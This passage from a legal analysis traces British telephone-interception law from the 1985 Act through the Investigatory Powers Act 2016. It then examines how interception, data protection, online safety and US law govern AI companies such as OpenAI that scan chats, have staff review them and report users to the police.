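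Much of the Act turned existing practice into law. Ministers still signed the warrants, and a senior judge still checked some of them afterwards. But ministers could no longer change the conditions by announcement, and anyone who tapped a public telephone line without a warrant now risked prison.

### The offence and its exemptions

Megarry had found no law against tapping. Section 1 made it a crime to intentionally intercept a communication on its way through the post or a public telephone system, punishable by up to two years in prison. Prosecutors in England and Wales needed the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions to bring a case.

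A "public" system was one that was run under a government licence and designated as public by a minister, whether or not the state owned it. By the summer of 1985 the government had sold just over half of British Telecom, which had taken over the telephone service from the Post Office, so the ban on tapping without a warrant applied from the start to a mostly privately owned company.

Section 1(3)(a) let that company intercept communications without a warrant for "purposes connected with the provision" of postal or telephone services, or to enforce any legislation on how people used them. An engineer could listen to a faulty line, and the company could look for customers who made menacing calls or evaded charges. This monitoring needed no minister's approval and had no time limit. The Act's Commissioner reviewed how ministers used their powers, and its Tribunal looked for warrants that broke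 the rules, so neither had a duty to examine the company's own monitoring.

Parliament did not define how close the connection with the service had to be. A telephone company that recorded every call to catch burglars would have had trouble relying on this exemption. An AI company that scans for breaches of its usage policy has a better case, since it is policing its own service. Its case weakens when the company looks for signs that a user will hurt somebody offline. The question hardly arose in 1985 because no telephone company could listen to everyone.

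Another exemption covered anyone who had reasonable grounds to believe that either the sender or the recipient had consented. The police could therefore record a kidnapper's call if the victim's family agreed. An AI company is the recipient of its users' messages, so it could presumably have relied on its own consent to read them.

### Warrants signed by ministers

A Secretary of State could issue a warrant only if he considered it necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for safeguarding the country's economic well-being. The economic ground applied only to information about people outside the British Islands. The Secretary of State also had to consider whether the authorities could reasonably get the information in another way.

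Parliament defined serious crime but left "national security" undefined. An offence counted as serious if an adult with no record could expect at least three years in prison for it, which was the Home Office's old test. It also counted if it involved violence, produced substantial financial gain or was "conduct by a large number of persons in pursuit of a common purpose". The common-purpose test could cover minor offences at a big demonstration. But a minister who wanted a wider definition now had to ask Parliament for it, whereas Whitelaw had widened it in 1982 without asking.

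An ordinary warrant named one person or one set of premises and listed the telephone numbers or postal addresses to intercept. It could now cover several lines instead of one, and the minister could add more later. Hansard (2000) records 172 changes to serious crime warrants in the last five months of 1998.

Parliament set looser rules for communications that people sent or received outside the British Islands. A warrant for these "external" communications described a class of communications instead of naming a person, and the minister signed a certificate describing the material that officials could examine. The certificate could not specify an address in the British Islands, except to deal with terrorism, and then for no more than three months.

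A warrant normally lasted two months. In an urgent case, a senior official could sign one with the minister's express authorisation, but it lapsed after the second working day unless the minister renewed it. The minister could normally renew a crime warrant for a month at a time, and a national security or economic warrant for six months.

Section 6 required the minister to make whatever arrangements he considered necessary to keep copying and disclosure of the recordings to a minimum and to ensure that officials destroyed each copy once they no longer needed it. Parliament did not require him to publish the arrangements, and the government later lost a case in Strasbourg because he had not.

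No judge took part in issuing a warrant. Sir Thomas Bingham, who became Commissioner in 1992, wrote that officials were free to consult him beforehand but did not, and that doing so routinely "would not be practicable". The European Court of Human Rights quotes his account in *Liberty and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2008). Applying the 1985 Act's model to AI companies would therefore mean that a politician decides in private and a judge looks at a sample later. That may be better than leaving the decision to the company, but it is probably not what most people understand by "warrant".

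### Metering records

The European Court had also condemned the Post Office's informal supply of metering records to the police. Parliament responded by rewriting section 45 of the Telecommunications Act 1984. The new section made it an offence, punishable by a fine, for someone who worked for a public telephone system to disclose how a customer had used it, other than in the course of duty. The offence did not apply to "any disclosure which is made for the prevention or detection of crime".

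The police needed no warrant or court order for such a disclosure. The crime did not have to be serious, and they did not have to show that they had tried other sources. The Post Office had generally insisted on both conditions, so the statute was looser than the policy it replaced. Parliament had introduced a prohibition where there had been none, but with an exception wide enough for the practice to continue. The Court found this sufficient in 2001, when it accepted in *P.G. and J.H. v. the United Kingdom* that the police had lawfully obtained a list of the numbers dialled from a flat.

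The exception also covered the content of calls. If an engineer testing a line in 1987 overheard a customer planning a robbery, section 1 allowed him to listen, because he was maintaining the service, and section 45 allowed him to tell the police. He needed no warrant for either. OpenAI's human review and voluntary referral work in much the same way, except that OpenAI searches for signs of violence, whereas the engineer would have overheard the plan by accident.

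### The Commissioner, the Tribunal and the courts

The Commissioner was a serving or former senior judge whom the Prime Minister appointed to keep the warrants under review. Diplock had done similar work without statutory powers. Under section 8, officials and telephone staff had to give the Commissioner whatever documents he required. He reported every year to the Prime Minister, who laid the report before Parliament but could leave out anything that would harm national security, the fight against serious crime or the economy.

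Anyone who believed that someone had intercepted their communications could complain to the Tribunal, which consisted of five experienced lawyers. It checked whether there was a warrant against the complainant or their home or work address, and whether the minister had broken the rules in issuing it. Like a court conducting judicial review, the Tribunal asked whether the minister had acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether it would have made the same decision. If it found a breach, it could cancel the warrant, order officials to destroy the recordings and award compensation.

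When a complaint failed, the Tribunal told the complainant only that there had been no contravention of sections 2 to 5. It gave no reasons and could not say whether anyone had been listening. The complainant could not appeal, and no court could question the decision. He got the same letter whether the police had tapped his line under a proper warrant or had never touched it. He very likely got it even if they had tapped his line without a warrant, because there was then no warrant for the Tribunal to find fault with.

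Section 9 also barred anyone in court from producing evidence or asking a question tending to suggest that a minister had issued a warrant, or that an official or telephone worker had intercepted a call illegally. The exceptions included prosecutions for illegal interception and the Tribunal's own proceedings. In practice, section 9 prevented prosecutors from using intercepted calls as evidence. If it had applied at Malone's trial, his barrister could not have asked whether there had been a warrant.

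### What the Commissioners found

The first Commissioner, Lord Justice Lloyd, chose most of the warrants he examined at random and asked whether each was "really needed", a stricter test than the Tribunal's. According to the European Commission of Human Rights' *Christie v. the United Kingdom* (1994), in six years he found no warrant that he thought ministers could not justify. He reported in 1990 that more than 40% of the interceptions the police requested, and almost 50% of those customs requested, had led to arrests.

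Bingham, his successor, found mistakes but no case in which anyone had knowingly cut corners. In 1992 officials tapped some wrong numbers and were slow to stop tapping after ministers cancelled warrants. They destroyed the recordings when the errors came to light. Bingham added that officials now routinely reported such errors to the Commissioner. That is to their credit, but he would have had difficulty discovering any they did not report.

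The Act did not make interception rarer. The Home Secretary issued 756 telecommunications warrants in 1992, compared with 411 telephone warrants in 1979, and a single warrant could by then cover several lines. The growth does not prove abuse. Lloyd attributed most of the Home Secretary's warrants to serious crime, especially drug smuggling, and said that by 1991 no warrants remained against individual "subversives".

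Lloyd thought one of the main safeguards lay outside the government. British Telecom and the Post Office would not intercept anything unless they held the warrant or were satisfied that the minister had signed it. A police force that wanted to tap a public line without permission therefore needed help from a separate organisation, whose staff could go to prison for giving it. AI companies' monitoring has no equivalent check, because the company that wants to read a conversation already holds it.

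The Commissioner, Lloyd, wrote in his first report that he could not know, or easily find out, whether anyone had intercepted calls unlawfully. "That is a job for the police", he added. In 1997 the Prime Minister, John Major, confirmed to the MP David Alton that neither the Commissioner nor the Tribunal had any statutory power to investigate allegations of interception without a warrant (Hansard, 1997). The police could investigate, but complainants often suspected the police of the interception.

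### The Tribunal's record

The Tribunal investigated about 640 complaints between April 1986 and the end of 1998, going by the yearly figures in Hansard, and never found a breach.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Ministers issued a few hundred warrants a year in a country of 57 million people, so most of those who suspected a tap were probably wrong. The people with the best grounds for complaint may have been those whose numbers officials had tapped by mistake, and they had no reason to suspect anything. In 1992 the Commissioner found contraventions, but the Tribunal found none in the 45 complaints before it. The Act did not require anyone to tell the people affected. A tribunal for AI users would face the same difficulty with voluntary referrals unless companies had to disclose them to the user at some point.

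In 1991 a television documentary reported that GCHQ, the government's signals intelligence agency, had routinely intercepted telexes from East European trade unions to Campbell Christie, the general secretary of the Scottish Trades Union Congress. A former employee described a program called "the Dictionary" that picked out key names and words. Christie complained to the Tribunal, which told him there had been no contravention. He then took his complaint about the system to Strasbourg.

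The European Commission of Human Rights rejected his case in June 1994, by a majority, without sending it to the Court. It assumed for the sake of argument that GCHQ had intercepted the telexes. It accepted that the Act did not define "national security", but thought the Commissioner had explained the term well enough in his public reports. The Tribunal had not upheld any complaint, but this did not persuade the Commission that the safeguards were failing. The Commission conceded that review by a court or supervision by members of Parliament would have added protection. But it allowed governments wide latitude over national security, and held that the Act met the minimum requirements.

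The Tribunal also could not investigate a warrant for external communications, as Lloyd pointed out in 1986, unless the warrant's certificate specified an address in the British Islands, which the Act allowed only for terrorism. If GCHQ obtained the telexes in Christie's complaint under such a warrant, as seems likely for messages from abroad, the Tribunal had no power to examine it.

### Alison Halford's office telephone

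Alison Halford was an assistant chief constable in Merseyside and the most senior woman in the British police. In 1990, after the force repeatedly passed her over for promotion, she began a sex discrimination case against her chief constable and the Home Secretary. She came to believe that colleagues were listening to her calls to collect material for the defence. She had two telephones in her office, one for private use, and the chief constable had assured her she could deal with the case while on duty.

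Those telephones belonged to the force's internal network. The Act covered only public systems, so the police needed no warrant to listen and committed no offence under the Act if they did. The Independent reported that the Home Office had told Halford's MP, Alton, the same thing. When Halford raised the matter in her discrimination case, the Home Secretary's barrister argued that section 9 prevented her from producing her evidence. The Interception Tribunal told her there had been no contravention.

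In Strasbourg the government argued that she could not reasonably have expected privacy on her employer's telephones. Its barrister said that employers should in principle be able to monitor such calls without the employee's knowledge. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, because there was no evidence that anyone had warned her of monitoring, and the private telephone and the chief constable's assurance had given her more reason to expect privacy. The government accepted that any interference with her rights could not have been in accordance with the law, because no law regulated internal networks. The Court found breaches of Article 8 and of her right to a remedy, and awarded her £10,000.

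She lost her claim about her home telephone, which was on the public network. Her evidence came from an anonymous source who said that the police had been checking transcripts, and the Court did not think it showed a reasonable likelihood that anyone had tapped that line. The government would neither confirm nor deny a tap.

The case closely resembles monitoring by AI companies in one respect: the owner of a communications system was monitoring its users, and Parliament had regulated only outsiders and public networks. But the owner here was a police force, which Article 8 plainly binds. AI companies also publish policies about monitoring, so they could argue that they had warned their users, which Merseyside Police could not.

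### The ruling on external communications

The civil liberties group Liberty and two Irish organisations said that from 1990 to 1997 the Ministry of Defence ran a tower at Capenhurst in Cheshire that could intercept 10,000 telephone channels at once between Dublin and London. The three organisations had regularly spoken to one another over that link, and some of the calls contained legal advice. In September 1999, after a television report about the site, they complained to the Tribunal and the Director of Public Prosecutions.

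The Director passed the complaint to the police, who said they could not finish an investigation until the Tribunal had finished its own. In December the Tribunal found no contravention, without saying whether there had been a warrant. The groups pointed out that they still did not know whether anyone had committed a crime. The police made further inquiries and reported in April 2000 that these had not revealed an offence. Each body had done roughly what the Act required, but the complainants still did not know whether there had been a warrant or an offence.

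The European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour in July 2008. The government did not admit intercepting their calls, but agreed that the Court could proceed as if it had. It also accepted that a warrant for external communications could in principle have caught any call or message sent or received outside the British Islands. The Court called the power to capture such communications "virtually unfettered". Officials could then choose which of them to read or listen to, also within very broad limits.

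The government relied on the section 6 arrangements. A senior Home Office official described some of them: staff were trained, an official who wanted material had to ask a separate branch to extract it, and managers supervised the work from the same room. Successive Commissioners had checked and approved the arrangements. The Court held that the public could not know what the arrangements were, and that the Commissioner's approval, though an important safeguard, did not make them clearer because he could not reveal them either. It did not find that anyone had broken them. Germany had put comparable rules in a statute without apparent harm.

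This went further than the Commission had gone in *Christie*, and the Court said its approach had evolved since then. An independent auditor's approval could not make up for the rules being secret. The same reasoning counts against relying on private auditors for AI companies. If an auditor approved the unpublished "structured criteria" that OpenAI's staff use to rate risk, users would know that somebody had checked the criteria, but not what they were.

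### The 2000 Act and *Kennedy*

Parliament had replaced the 1985 interception rules before the Court decided *Liberty*. Jack Straw, the Home Secretary, announced a review of the rules in 1998 and told MPs in March 1999 that it would address private networks (Hansard, 1999). The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 took effect in October 2000.

Ministers still signed the warrants, but they now also had to believe that an interception was proportionate to its aim. The government had to publish a code of practice that both Houses of Parliament approved. The Act extended to private networks. Someone who controlled a private network did not commit a crime by listening in on it, but the person overheard could sue in some circumstances. From 2004 a senior police officer could require a telephone company to hand over its call records, so the police no longer had to rely on the company's goodwill.

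A new Investigatory Powers Tribunal took over from the old one. It could hear human rights claims and complaints about interception without a warrant, and it published its rulings on points of law. Complainants still rarely won. The tribunal first upheld a complaint in 2005, and by the end of 2013 it had upheld ten of 1,673.

Malcolm Kennedy was one of those who failed. A court had convicted him of killing a man who shared his police cell, and he maintained that the police had framed him. After his release he ran a small removals business and campaigned against miscarriages of justice. He said customers' calls were not getting through, and suspected interception. The Tribunal told him in January 2005 that it had made no determination in his favour, which meant either that nobody had intercepted his communications or that someone had done so lawfully.

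Kennedy challenged the new system in the European Court of Human Rights and lost. In *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the judges examined the rules for intercepting communications within Britain. The code was public. Each warrant had to specify one person or one set of premises, so officials could not collect calls indiscriminately in bulk. Anyone who suspected their communications had been intercepted could go to the Tribunal, whereas in many other countries people could complain only after the authorities had notified them. The Commissioner could see the files and reported errors, none of which appeared to be deliberate.

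The Court repeated its earlier view that it is in principle desirable for a judge to supervise surveillance. But it did not require a judge to approve each warrant, and accepted a minister's decision followed by the Commissioner's checks and the Tribunal's power to investigate. Its reasons depended heavily on the warrant naming a target, whereas AI companies scan everyone's conversations. The Court later dealt with bulk interception under the 2000 Act in *Big Brother Watch*.

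### Judges approve the warrants

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 went further than *Kennedy* required. A minister still decides whether to issue an interception warrant, but a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must normally approve it before it takes effect. In urgent cases the warrant can take effect first, and a Judicial Commissioner reviews it within three working days of issue. If a Judicial Commissioner refuses approval, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the Commissioners' office, to reconsider.

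The judge reviews the minister's conclusions on whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate, using the principles of judicial review, as the 1985 Tribunal did. But a judge now considers every interception warrant that a minister issues, usually before anyone listens, whereas the Tribunal looked at a warrant only if someone complained and the old Commissioner saw only a sample. Today's Commissioner must also tell people about a serious error that affected them, if he considers telling them to be in the public interest. Under the 1985 Act, nobody had to tell people that officials had tapped their numbers by mistake.

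The present Tribunal has also become less willing to maintain government secrecy. On 19 November 2026 it confirmed that the Home Secretary had issued Apple with a secret order concerning its encrypted iCloud storage, although the government argued that confirming this would damage national security. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, describe this as the first time a British court or tribunal had publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The Tribunal will still hear crucial parts of the case in private.

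Most official requests now concern data about communications. EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) reported that Dan Jarvis, the security minister, cited more than 350,000 authorisations for "targeted data" in 2025. He was probably referring to communications data, the modern equivalent of metering records, so the figure is not comparable with the 756 interception warrants of 1992. Authorisations for communications data do not go through a minister and a judge. Independent officials decide most of them, and it is hard to see how ministers and judges could consider so many individually.

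The Commissioner's report for 2025 came out on 29 October 2026 and listed four serious errors. It also criticised GCHQ for failing to account for thousands of memory sticks, hard drives and other storage devices, some of which may contain intercepted data. According to *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices, watchdog says* (Martin, 2026), the Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, said that the underlying problems had first come up several years earlier and that GCHQ had still not established how many devices it had lost.

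## What law governs the monitoring of British users today?

The man in Leeds has a contract with OpenAI's American arm, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which OpenAI describes as operating under American law. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, also names this company as the provider of ChatGPT in its *Register of categorised services*, which lists services with extra duties. British law still applies to much of what OpenAI does with his messages, because OpenAI offers him the service in Britain. American law may limit what OpenAI can send to the police in Leeds.

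Legislation on interception, data protection and online safety governs how AI companies may monitor their users. Parliament wrote most of it with other services in mind and has not passed a statute specifically on monitoring by AI companies.

### Is reading a chat interception?

Section 3 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a communication in the United Kingdom without lawful authority. The maximum sentence and the limits on who can prosecute are the same as under the 1985 Act. Lawful authority can come from a warrant, the consent of both parties, or an exception for service providers. OpenAI would therefore need a warrant only if its monitoring was interception and neither consent nor the exception covered it.

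The man's messages are communications even though a machine answers him, because the Act's definition of the term, in *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, includes signals that convey anything "between a person and a thing".

Whether anyone intercepts the messages is less clear. Under section 4 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a person intercepts a message only if they modify or interfere with a telecommunication system, or monitor what passes through it, and this makes the message's content available to "a person who is not the sender or intended recipient". Interception can happen while the message is travelling or while the system is storing it, so a conversation from last March that is still in the man's chat history has the same protection as one he is typing now.

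OpenAI's obvious answer is that it is the intended recipient, and that its reviewers, including any contractors, read chats on its behalf.

The man could reply that he intended his messages only for the software. Parliament accepted that a thing can be at one end of a communication, and elsewhere in the definitions it distinguished a thing from a person. If ChatGPT is the recipient, a reviewer is a person who is neither sender nor recipient, and making the chat available to her could be interception. The word "intended" also suggests that the sender's expectations matter, and few people who confide in a chatbot expect a contractor to read their messages.

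OpenAI's argument is probably stronger. Software has no legal personality, and the man's reading would mean that any company commits interception when it checks what customers have typed into its automated helpline. But no British court appears to have decided the point, and the statute does not settle it.

Scanning alone is less likely to amount to the offence, because a classifier is not a person. But a company can also intercept a message by diverting or recording it so that somebody can see it later, and software that queues flagged conversations for reviewers arguably does that. None of this matters if OpenAI is the recipient of the message.

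That defence is weaker when a chatbot opens a user's mailbox. The AI company is neither the sender nor the recipient of an email from the former colleague to the man in Leeds. If a reviewer read that email while the mail system was storing it, the company would need some other justification.

### Where the reviewer sits

Even if reading chats is interception, the offence may not apply to OpenAI. Interception counts as taking place in the United Kingdom only if it is carried out "by conduct within the United Kingdom". A public telecommunication system must also be located in the United Kingdom, and a private one must include some apparatus there. A reviewer in California who opens a chat on a server in Virginia almost certainly does not commit the offence.

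If OpenAI moved her to its London office, her conduct would be in Britain, but a court would still have to decide whether the system that stored the chat was also in Britain. Even if it was, OpenAI would commit no offence if the court classed it as a private system, because Parliament exempted anyone with a right to control the system's operation or use. It seems odd that the criminal law could depend on where a company has its offices, though the limit made more sense when tapping a telephone meant being near the wire.

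### Consent and the exception for service providers

Under the 1985 Act, one party's consent was enough. Now both the sender and the intended recipient must consent. One party's consent is enough only with a surveillance authorisation, which is a procedure for public authorities. If a reviewer was not the recipient, OpenAI would have to show that the man had agreed to let her read his chats. It would no doubt point to the terms he accepted when he opened his account, but it is debatable whether clicking "agree" on a long document is real consent to this.

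The exception for service providers is more useful to the company. Under section 45, in *Part 2 Lawful interception of communications*, someone who provides a telecommunications service may intercept communications for purposes relating to:

- the provision or operation of the service, including protecting its systems;
- the enforcement, in relation to the service, of legislation on the use of such services or the content of what people send through them;
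- services or facilities that prevent or restrict the viewing or publication of content, such as family filters.

Telephone companies had a similar exception in 1985, but it did not mention the content of communications. Parliament attached no time limit to the current exception and did not require a minister or judge to approve its use.

Scanning for hacking or spam plainly falls within it. Searching for child abuse images probably does too, since there is legislation against that content. A search that picks up the man's interest in his former colleague's daily routine is harder to fit in. OpenAI could argue that refusing to let people plan murders with ChatGPT is part of operating ChatGPT. That argument has some force, but if a court accepted it, a provider could search for almost any wrongdoing by banning that wrongdoing in its terms.

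### Is OpenAI a telecommunications operator?

OpenAI can use the exception only if it provides a telecommunications service. The definition includes any service that involves "facilitating the creation, management or storage of communications" that people send, or may send, over a telecommunication system. The government has long read this definition as covering webmail, messaging apps and cloud storage. ChatGPT probably qualifies because it stores conversations and drafts people's emails. A company that offers such a service to people in the United Kingdom is a telecommunications operator wherever it is based.

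A provider need not own the telecommunication system its customers use. It is enough to give people the means to use somebody else's, and the internet is such a system. This answers the objection that a telecommunication system must exist "for the purpose of facilitating the transmission of communications", a description that does not fit well with an AI company's own computers, which write essays and debug code.

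In 2024 Parliament widened the definition of an operator again. Under *Part 4 Notices* of the amending Act, an operator can also be a company whose system is entirely abroad and outside British control, if another business uses that system to serve people in the United Kingdom. This could include an American AI company whose model a British firm uses in its app.

The Home Secretary can order an operator to keep data or to maintain the technical means of complying with warrants, and the police can obtain its records of who used the service and when. If OpenAI is an operator, these powers apply to it, but they do not restrict its own monitoring of its users.

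### Data protection law on scanning and human review

Data protection law probably governs scanning and human review more than the 2016 Act does. The main rules are in the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's data protection regulation that Britain kept when it left. They apply to foreign companies that offer services to people in Britain. OpenAI must have a lawful basis for using the man's data, collect no more than it needs, keep it no longer than necessary and tell him in general terms how it uses the data. The regulator can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

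One lawful basis for monitoring is the company's "legitimate interests". The company has to identify a genuine interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the user's rights. It does the weighing itself, and nobody has to approve the monitoring beforehand, though the regulator or a court may later disagree.

The man's chats may also reveal his mental health, his politics or his sex life. Parliament gave these kinds of data extra protection, so a company needs a further justification for using them. This is difficult for a chatbot company, because it cannot know whether a conversation contains such data until its software has processed it.

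### Reporting a user to the police

People in England have no general duty to report a crime that somebody else is planning. The main exception relevant here is terrorism. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, a person who has information that might help prevent an attack commits an offence if they fail to disclose it without a reasonable excuse. If the man in Leeds is a danger only to one former colleague, OpenAI does not have to report him, and data protection law determines whether it may.

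Until recently, a company that reported a customer would usually have relied on its legitimate interests, which it had to weigh against the customer's. Parliament removed that step for a list of "recognised legitimate interests" in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The list includes detecting, investigating or preventing crime, safeguarding vulnerable people, responding to emergencies and protecting national security. A company still has to show that using the data is necessary for one of these purposes.

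Parliament did not require the crime to be serious or the danger imminent. The 1985 exception for disclosing telephone records was about as broad. OpenAI's own test, an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, is much stricter than this part of British law requires, and the company could loosen it without Parliament amending anything.

The change may affect scanning as well as referral. A company that scans everyone's conversations to detect crime can argue that this too is a recognised legitimate interest. The dispute would then be about whether the scanning is necessary. A court might accept that a company needs to check for threats to life but not that it needs to check for shoplifting, although the word "crime" covers both.

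The list also covers a public body's request to a company for personal data. If the body states that it needs the data for its official functions, the company can supply it without weighing the customer's interests. The company can also refuse, as the Post Office could when the police asked for call records.

The police face a separate restriction when they ask for records rather than content. Under the 2016 Act, an official who knowingly or recklessly obtains communications data from a telecommunications operator without lawful authority commits an offence. If OpenAI is an operator, a detective who rang the company and informally asked when the man had logged in might commit this offence. An officer who opened a report that OpenAI had sent unprompted probably would not, because he had not asked for it.

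A report to the police would also contain an allegation of crime, a type of data that has special legal protection. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets a company use such data without the person's consent if this is necessary to prevent or detect an unlawful act and asking for consent would defeat that purpose. Most honest reports of a threat would meet this condition.

The crime exemption in the same Act releases a company from certain duties, such as telling a person what it is doing with his data or answering his request for a copy, where performing them would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. People sometimes describe the exemption as permission to give data to the police, but a company still needs a lawful basis for the disclosure itself.

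The exemption applies only to the extent that telling the user would be likely to cause such prejudice. In 2003, in a case about a prisoner who wanted to see reports on himself, the High Court held that "likely" in an earlier version of the rule meant a very significant and weighty chance. OpenAI could easily meet that standard on the day it reported the man, since a warning might lead him to destroy evidence. Suppose the police then visited him, found that he was writing a novel, and closed the case. If he asked OpenAI three months later who had received his data, it would probably have to tell him.

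This gives him something that OpenAI's policies do not promise, but only if he asks, and he would have little reason to ask unless the police had already visited him. The general duty to inform users does not require a company to tell them about each disclosure. A company can normally satisfy it with a line in its privacy policy about sharing data with law enforcement.

### The duty to report child sexual abuse

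Since 7 April 2026, the Online Safety Act 2023 has required providers of "user-to-user" services, on which people can come across content from other users, to report child sexual abuse to the National Crime Agency. Reporting was previously the company's choice. The duty covers grooming as well as images, according to Ofcom's *Duty to report child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content*. Foreign companies have to report only content with a link to the United Kingdom, such as the location of the suspect or victim.

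The duty to report applies to whatever a company detects, whether through its own software or a complaint from a user, but it does not require a company to look. If a company fails to report, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It is a crime to include false information in a report.

A company that already reports all relevant material to NCMEC, the American clearing house, does not have to report it again, because NCMEC passes British cases to the National Crime Agency. OpenAI's reports to NCMEC should therefore meet most of the British duty. OpenAI would still have to report any relevant material those reports omit, including material that is lawful in some countries but criminal in Britain.

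It is doubtful how far the duty applies to ChatGPT. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. ChatGPT searches the web, so Ofcom regulates it as a search service. *OSA categorisation*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that the additional duties for the largest search services apply to the search function and not to the underlying ChatGPT service.

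The reporting duty does not yet apply to search services, and Ofcom has said only that it will start at a later date. ChatGPT also lets people share conversations, which may make it a user-to-user service for the material they share. A photograph shown only to the chatbot does not easily fit the definition, because no other user can come across it.

The government wants to bring more chatbots within the Act. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law in April, lets ministers extend the online safety rules to "AI services", a term wide enough to cover any internet service that can produce AI-generated content. On 8 December the government began consulting on how to use that power (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations are due later that year.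 The department gave the example of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company. Ofcom could investigate Musk's social network, X, over sexualised images that Grok had created, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

The announcement was about illegal content that chatbots produce, and it did not mention reporting users who plan violence. The power is broader. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), ministers can also use it to deal with people who use AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences", the crimes that the Online Safety Act treats as most important, which include threats to kill. If ministers required AI companies to look for such threats, a company that scanned for them would be complying with legislation on content, and would have a much stronger case for relying on the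 exception for service providers.

### Forcing OpenAI to hand over data

Suppose now that a witness has told the police in Leeds about the man, and they want his chats. A targeted interception warrant under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* could cover stored conversations as well as new ones. But their force, West Yorkshire Police, cannot apply for one, because Parliament limited applications to the intelligence agencies and a few other bodies, including the National Crime Agency and the Metropolitan Police. Prosecutors also generally cannot use material from an interception warrant in court.

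A detective seeking evidence would be more likely to ask a judge for an order to produce the stored chats. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a judge can order someone to hand over confidential records if the records are likely to be of substantial value to the investigation of a serious enough offence. That power probably does not reach records that an American company keeps in America, so Parliament passed the Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act 2019, which lets a judge order a foreign company directly to produce records if Britain has a suitable agreement with that company's country.

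To get details such as the man's name or when he used ChatGPT, the police would use the separate procedure in the *Communications data code of practice*, which does not involve a judge. A recent amendment extended this procedure to details that a customer sends to open or keep an account, even if they are also the content of a message to the provider.

Section 9 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* prevents the police from avoiding the warrant rules by asking a foreign police force to intercept the man's messages. Anyone in the United Kingdom who wants foreign authorities to intercept the communications of a person in the British Islands needs a targeted warrant first. This restriction does not cover requests to OpenAI, because OpenAI is not a foreign authority.

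Under the UK–US Data Access Agreement, which took effect in October 2022, a British order for content can go straight to an American company. Before then, British police normally had to ask the American government for help under a treaty. An American prosecutor would then apply to an American judge for a warrant, and the process often took many months.

Each order must concern a crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least three years and must identify a specific account, person or device. A threat to kill carries up to ten years, so the case in Leeds would qualify. The British authorities cannot use the agreement to target Americans or anyone in the United States. The Home Office must certify that each order complies with the agreement. A company that thinks an order does not comply can object, first to the Home Office and then to the American government, which can block the order.

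The agreement applies to companies that enable the public to communicate, or to process or store computer data. ChatGPT seems to fit that description whether or not it is a telecommunications service. The US Justice Department told Congress in 2024 that British authorities had made more than 20,000 requests to American companies in the agreement's first two years, nearly all of them for interception. American authorities had made 63 requests to British companies.

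### What American law allows

Any obligation on OpenAI comes from the British order, not the agreement. The agreement lifts a restriction in an American law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, that might otherwise forbid the company to obey the order. The Act prohibits companies that offer certain communication and computing services to the public from disclosing the content of their customers' communications, except in listed circumstances. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that the Act protects foreigners whose messages are on an American company's servers.

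Companies can disclose content in response to an American warrant or a foreign government's order under an agreement like Britain's. They can also disclose it to NCMEC, or in an emergency if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. But Congress limited the emergency exception to disclosures to a "governmental entity", defined as a federal, state or local body in the United States, so the exception does not cover disclosures to West Yorkshire Police.

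On a strict reading, then, OpenAI could send the man's threats to the FBI, which could pass them to police in Leeds, but it could not use the emergency exception to send them to Leeds directly. This Act does not stop the company from voluntarily giving names, email addresses and other records to a foreign police force, because its restrictions on disclosing such records cover only disclosure to American governmental bodies.

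All this assumes that the Act covers chatbots, which is uncertain. Congress wrote it for two kinds of service that existed in 1986. One is an "electronic communication service", which lets users send or receive communications. Email is the standard example. ChatGPT users send messages, but mostly to the company's own system, and in 2001 a federal court in California held that letting customers send Amazon information through its website did not make Amazon such a service.

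A "remote computing service" offers the public computer storage or processing, which sounds more like ChatGPT. However, the Act bars the company from disclosing content only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to access it for other purposes. OpenAI trains its models on many personal users' chats unless they opt out, and its reviewers read some chats to enforce its policies. A court could decide that either practice takes those chats outside the Act. Business customers whose contracts rule out training would have a stronger claim to protection.

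OpenAI's policy on government requests cites the Act's provision on preserving data for investigators, which suggests that OpenAI thinks the Act applies to it, or finds it prudent to behave as if it does. If a court held that the Act did not apply, the Act would not require a warrant for chats, and American police might try to obtain them with a subpoena. The police would still have to deal with the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

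Even if the Act covers ChatGPT, it may not prevent a direct report to Leeds. A company can disclose a message with the consent of its "addressee or intended recipient", and OpenAI could argue, as it could in Britain, that it was the recipient because the man was writing to it.

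## Does the right to privacy bind a private company that monitors its own service?

The man in Leeds may feel that OpenAI's reviewers have invaded his privacy, even if the company has broken no British statute. But he cannot sue it for breaching Article 8, which forbids unjustified interference "by a public authority". The Human Rights Act 1998, which lets people enforce the Convention in British courts, also covers private bodies that perform "functions of a public nature", such as a company that runs a prison. Moderating a chatbot is very unlikely to count as a public function.

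*Malone* was narrower still, because the European Court of Human Rights considered only interception "by or on behalf of the police" in criminal investigations, and left out even customs and the Security Service. The Post Office was a public corporation, but the state would have been responsible for the tapping even if a private firm had owned the telephone exchange, because the Home Secretary ordered the interception and the police received the tapes.

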